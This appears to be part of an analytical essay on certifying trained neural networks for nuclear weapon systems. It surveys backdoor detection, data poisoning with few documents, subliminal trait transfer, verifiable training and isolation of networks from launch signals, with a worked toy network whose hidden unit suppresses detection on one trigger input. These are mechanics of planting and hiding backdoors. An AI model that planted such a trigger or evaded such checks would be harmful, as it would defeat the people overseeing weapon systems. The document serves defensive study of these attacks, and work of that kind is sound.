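| Kane and colleagues | Permission to train the suspect | The suspected behaviour | 12 of 12 distinguishable from clean models | No rate |

Most of the planted behaviours in these studies came from poisoned data or fine-tuning, and the people who planted them usually were not trying to defeat the detector being tested. Several studies also selected models in which the behaviour was strong. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations, so their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a behaviour develops more gradually. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that TrojAI did little work on more advanced attacks, and they leave defences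 against cryptographic backdoors to future research.

When Khilar trained new backdoors with the detector in mind, the most effective approach reduced the detector's success to zero, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Haselhorst and colleagues had a better result, since the backdoors they designed against their own method could not avoid detection without losing some of their effect. That is useful evidence, but it covers only the kind of attack they thought of, and a saboteur who can download a published scanner can keep trying new attacks until one works.

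The success of these detectors is consistent with the theorems about undetectable backdoors, because the theorems assume a saboteur with more access. Khilar interprets the 14 recovered triggers as an example of Kaneko's result that a defender can also learn any rule planted only through poisoned labels. A contractor is not limited to poisoning and could instead construct one of the provably undetectable backdoors.

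A clean scan is therefore better evidence against sabotage by an outside data supplier than against sabotage by the contractor who delivered the network. Suppose the chance of a backdoor was 1 percent before the scan, and the scanner finds 90 percent of ordinary backdoors, finds no constructed ones, and never raises a false alarm. If every saboteur would use an ordinary backdoor, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1 percent. If half would use a constructed one, it falls only to about 0.55 percent, and if all would, it stays at 1 percent. More tests on ordinary backdoors would measure the 90 percent more precisely, but the certifier still would not know which kind her contractor would use.

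## The nuclear review applied step by step to a trained network

A clean scan is weak evidence that a network from a dishonest contractor is free of sabotage, but nuclear reviewers do not rely on a single check for ordinary software either. They read the code, look for parts that never run, rebuild the program, control the tools, and divide the work among people who do not report to one another. If the Air Force had to put a radar classifier through the same steps, the review would cover its weights, because the Department of the Air Force counts external parameters as software.

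### Reading the source

Nobody can read the classifier's rule in its code or its weights, so the closest thing to a source text is the training program and the training data that produced the weights. People can read the program, but the data may be far too large to read.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, the largest on 260 billion tokens. One person would need about 6,500 working years to read that much, at 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token.

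The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the trigger produce gibberish, but 100 were not. This held even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The result contradicts the assumption in earlier work that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

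A reviewer would have to read a random 1.2 percent of the documents, about 78 years' work, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 250. An AI reader could read them all and would easily notice the 250, because so much of each is nonsense. But a saboteur would write documents that look ordinary. On the other hand, producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more examples.

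Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that clean data can also have the opposite effect. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists still answered in English. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined lists answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the prompts that didn't.

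Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. The poisoned lists always pair the number task with the name Michael, so training can link German to either one and tends to link it to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which makes the name the better predictor of German.

Their experiment with a small image classifier is closer to the radar example. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, adding the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 made the network mistake 9.8 percent of them for a 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that rate rose to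 60.5 percent.

A program office that tests each supplier's data separately could therefore approve two files that together produce a backdoor. The saboteur would need to control only one file if an honest supplier happened to provide the contrast in the other. Reviewers should test networks trained on the complete mixture, although they would still have to enter the trigger to see the backdoor's effect. More generally, training data can pass a screen for harmful content and still make a network behave badly.

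A radar data set could be small enough to read. At one track a minute, a reviewer could look at 100,000 tracks in under a year. The reviewer would struggle to know which tracks to object to, because a track with an odd speed and altitude and the label "harmless" could be sabotage, a clerical error or a correctly labelled weather balloon.

### Looking for code that never runs

Statement coverage testing is useless on a plain feedforward network, where data pass straight from the first layer to the last, because a single input can run every instruction.

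Take a tiny network with four sensors, x₁ to x₄, each of which gives 1 for "missile" and 0 for "nothing". The network should report a missile if at least two sensors do. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2)

y = h₁ − 5h₂

The network reports a missile if y is greater than 0. The first unit does the honest work, and the second is a backdoor.

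| Sensors | h₁ | h₂ | y | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Missile |
| 0100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | −3 | Nothing, although three sensors see a missile |

The computer carries out all three calculations for every input, so the first test already gives full coverage. If the programmer writes "max" as an "if" statement that both units share, the input 1100 alone produces both outcomes, because one sum is positive and the other negative. Neither result is evidence about what happens at 1011.

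Reviewers could instead record which units ever give a value above zero. That would work well here, because h₂ stays at zero for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and the signs of its weights (+, −, +, +) reveal the trigger. But in a large network, many harmless units respond only to rare inputs, and a saboteur can spread the backdoor over units that are often active. Deleting the rarely active units would be equivalent to removing unused code. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that this kind of repair often makes a network less accurate.

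The ban on self-modifying code is easier to apply to a trained network. The weights should stay fixed while the network is in use, because a network that kept learning would soon differ from the one the reviewers examined.

### Rebuilding the network

To rebuild a network, reviewers would train it again. If P is the training program, X the data and R the random numbers, they would check whether

Train(P, X, R) = D,

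where D is the delivered set of weights. An exact match would prove that D came from this program, these data and these random numbers. Nobody could have edited the weights afterwards or slipped in extra examples. But a rebuild of ordinary software connects the object code to a text that people have read, whereas this one connects the weights to data that nobody may be able to judge. If X contains poison, the rebuild will reproduce the backdoor exactly.

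The random numbers need separate protection, because a saboteur can plant a backdoor by tampering with them alone. Besides having several organizations generate the numbers jointly, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the reviewers could supply them or that the contractor could prove that it drew them properly. A nuclear programme could also take a short seed from a public source once the code and data are final, and compute all the random numbers from it.

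"Every" has to include the order of the training examples, because a saboteur can plant a backdoor just by rearranging them, as Jia and colleagues note. The rules should also allow only one seed, because a contractor who could try a million and keep the one they preferred would regain some control over the result.

Different computer chips add the same numbers in different orders, which causes tiny rounding differences that can grow during training until the weights no longer match. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solved this for three types of Nvidia chip by having the trainer record how it rounded close cases so that an auditor could copy those choices.

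The trainer and the auditor got exactly matching results for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor. If their results differ, they compare records from the middle of the run, then from the middle of the half in which they diverged, and so on. In a run of a million updates, about 20 comparisons would find the first update they disagree about, and a third party would have to repeat only that update to see who is right.

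| Method | Largest network in the tests | Cost | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues: an auditor repeats all the training | 117 million weights | 1.2 to 1.7 times normal training time for each party | At least one honest auditor |
| Liu and Sharma: random updates are rerun | 2 billion weights | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | A checking program that the trainer cannot alter |
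| Jia and colleagues: several providers repeat parts of the training | Image and text classifiers | Extra training at each provider | Providers that do not collude |
| Cryptographic proof of every update | About 10 million weights | From under a second to 22 minutes per update | Cryptographic assumptions |

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a fingerprint of the weights and data at each update and links the records so that nobody can change one later. To reduce the auditor's work, it reruns only 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random, and checks that the recorded results are right. In tests, it caught nearly every attempt to add or swap enough data to plant a backdoor.

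The sample is less likely to catch a saboteur who needs only a few false updates. The chance that the reruns miss all k false updates is 0.99ᵏ, which is about 5 percent for 300 updates but 99 percent for a single one, and a single false update could in principle replace all the weights. The practical version also depends on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter it. A certifier who refuses unreadable code would have to refuse this checker too, or use a slower cryptographic version.

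Jia and colleagues send the same stretch of training to several cloud companies and compare the networks that come back, without requiring an exact match. Honest companies should return similar networks, so a network that was also taught a backdoor should be noticeably different. When half of the companies were malicious and each had its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6 percent of the malicious companies. It would not detect poisoned data, because every honest company would train on the same poisoned examples and return a network with the same backdoor.

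Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting an auditor, but they have been very slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training update on 16 images. Their own method handled the same update in six seconds. According to Liu and Sharma, a 2025 system needs less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a network because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness.

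A certifier also has to check what a "proof of training" covers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training update from proofs that take less computation but cover only some property of the trained network. For example, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a language model reaches a claimed score on a set of test texts. This second kind of proof does not rule out a backdoor, since a backdoored network can earn the same score.

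Reviewers would not need these shortcuts for a radar classifier with a few million weights. They could repeat all of its training, so the rebuild could be at least as strict as it is for ordinary software. They would have to start from the beginning, however, because if the contractor had adapted a public model, a rebuild that started from that model would not show how the model itself was made.

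### Trusting the tools

Thompson's compiler added a backdoor that did not appear in any source code. Developers often use one model, the teacher, to write or label training data for another, the student, which gives the teacher a similar power.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Student models trained only on those numbers sometimes came to favor cats too, though the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model.

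A reviewer who read the numbers would find nothing wrong with them, just as a reviewer of Thompson's source code would have found nothing wrong there. If the student later taught another model, it might pass the trait on again, much as the corrupt compiler passed its backdoor to the compilers it built.

The mechanisms differ, though. The source code in Thompson's attack was clean, whereas the teacher's numbers must carry some trace of the trait, so a statistical test could in principle find it. Thompson's compiler also inserted the code he wanted every time it recognized its target, while a teacher only sometimes passes on a trait, and then only as a general tendency. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passes only when teacher and student start from the same weights, so a programme could block this route by choosing an unrelated teacher. The 2026 paper argues that the effect comes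 from LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. If that is right, ordinary full training may be much less exposed.

An unrelated teacher resembles the second compiler in diverse double-compiling, but it does not provide the same test. Diverse double-compiling works because the compiler's source code determines what the final object code should be, so any difference needs an explanation. There is no such standard for a student's weights. Two teachers free of sabotage would still produce different students, so a bit-for-bit difference between the students would not be evidence of sabotage.

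The safest way to train a weapon component is without a teacher model. Developers could train a radar classifier on recorded tracks, and on simulated ones where recordings are scarce. The simulator would be ordinary software that reviewers can read. Reviewers could also use diverse double-compiling to check the compiler that built the training program, but they would still depend on large numerical libraries and on the chips' own software. If a corrupt library altered the weights in the same way during the original training and the rebuild, the two sets of weights would match, and comparing them would not reveal the change.

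### Separating duties

No single person should control everything that shapes the weights. Kaneko lists six routes by which information about a trigger can reach a network, and a programme could assign people and controls to each:

| Route | Who could use it | Control from nuclear practice | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Analysts who mark tracks as missiles or harmless | Two analysts label each track separately | Both follow a manager's dishonest instructions |
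| Training inputs | People who record, simulate or select tracks | Signed records of origin; one group collects and another selects | Someone selects genuine tracks for a harmful purpose |
| Random numbers | Whoever runs the training | Public seed, drawn after the data are final | Little, if the rebuild matches |
| Weights | The contractor, computer administrators, anyone who converts or stores the file | Independent rebuild, then a bit-for-bit check of the fielded copy | Little, if the rebuild includes every conversion |
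| A secret supplied in service | People who write the settings | Settings go through the review as software | A harmless-looking setting activates the backdoor |
| An outside program that the network consults | Whoever runs that program | No outside connections | False data from the sensors, which the network needs |

Conversion is easy to overlook. Engineers often round the weights to fewer digits so the network fits on a small processor. Someone could alter the file at that stage, so the rebuild should end with the exact file that goes into the weapon system.

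The rules on managerial independence and waiting periods could apply to networks unchanged. The rule that sends suspected sabotage straight to the safety branch would probably help less, because a wrong label is even easier to excuse as a mistake than a mismatched number format.

Dividing the work can also hide a problem. Clarke and colleagues found that a mixture of unusual and ordinary tracks can create a backdoor, but if a different organization supplies each kind, neither has the complete mixture. Some reviewers therefore need access to everything, although this access makes them valuable targets for a saboteur.

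### Keeping the network away from critical signals

A designer can avoid much of the problem by making sure the network cannot affect a critical signal. The Department of the Air Force already requires developers to isolate surety-critical functions from everything else. It also bans general-purpose computers from components that affect critical signals, and allows them only for limited uses such as test equipment.

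Suppose that a small program, the gate, decides whether to send a launch signal. It has four yes-or-no inputs. A and B are two human actions, V is a valid authorization code, and N is the network's report of an attack. The gate should follow the rule

launch = A and B and V,

which ignores N. Reviewers can test all 16 combinations of inputs. These form eight pairs that differ only in N, and if the gate gives the same answer within each pair, the network's report cannot change the decision. That holds for any set of weights, including one with an undetectable backdoor. A real gate would also remember earlier inputs, so reviewers would have to test its internal states too, but they could keep these few.

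The result covers only the connection that the reviewers tested, so the network must not share memory with the gate. According to the Department of the Air Force, using separate cores of one processor is generally not enough, because the cores usually share memory. Separate processors would be safer. If the network only has to send messages to a screen, designers could use a link that can physically carry data in only one direction.

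They might also let the network block a launch:

launch = A and B and V and N.

A hidden function could then prevent an authorized launch but could not cause an unauthorized one. The manual does not treat a launch signal that fails to arrive as a safety problem, and it exempts some navigation data from independent review if the data can only prevent a launch or release. But the weapons must also work when the president orders their use, and this design would give a saboteur a way to disable them. Safing commands need the reverse arrangement, in which a network could be allowed to request one but never to stop one.

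The two human actions correspond to an existing rule. Before software sends the final, irreversible launch or release signal, the Department of the Air Force requires "two distinct human affirmations" that nobody could make by accident. Prearming followed by authorization is one acceptable sequence. After both affirmations, the software may send this signal automatically. The rule requires two actions but not necessarily two people, so a programme needs a further rule if two people must agree.

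Isolation rules out several uses a military might want. A network could not check the weapon's location before arming, and it could not combine navigation sources for that purpose, because such software would most likely need a cross-check analysis. It also could not guard a weapon system without human involvement or judge whether an order is genuine. For these jobs, designers would have to use ordinary code or leave the decision to a person.

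### Advice that misleads

Isolation protects the path from a human decision to the weapon, but a network that only gives advice can influence the decision. The Department of the Air Force exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety certification because an operator enters the targeting data, and that action establishes human intent. If a backdoored network in the planning software suggested the wrong coordinates, and the operator trusted and entered them, every later signal would transmit a genuine human instruction.

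Requiring two officers to act together helps little if both rely on the same network's display, because a false missile track could fool them both. It helps even less when the network hides a real missile, because the officers then have no reason to act.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes safeguards that nuclear states developed because a few people control enormous force. One is containment, which limits how much of the force a single compromised part can affect and avoids a weakness that all parts share. For warning systems, this would mean not giving every command centre the same network. Another is to require more than one party's agreement to commit the force. Torges expects commanders to welcome containment because it protects their control, but often to resist the agreement requirement because it limits what they can do alone.

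Under the Air Force manual, two independent navigation sources that rely on different physical effects may not need independent review, because a fault in one should not appear in the other. The software that combines them most likely does need a cross-check analysis. This is a useful model for advice such as early warning, where satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missile later. A network that merges the two could falsify both at once, so officers should also see the original readings, delivered by software that reviewers can read. Comparing these with the network's report would take time, and during a missile attack officers might have only minutes.
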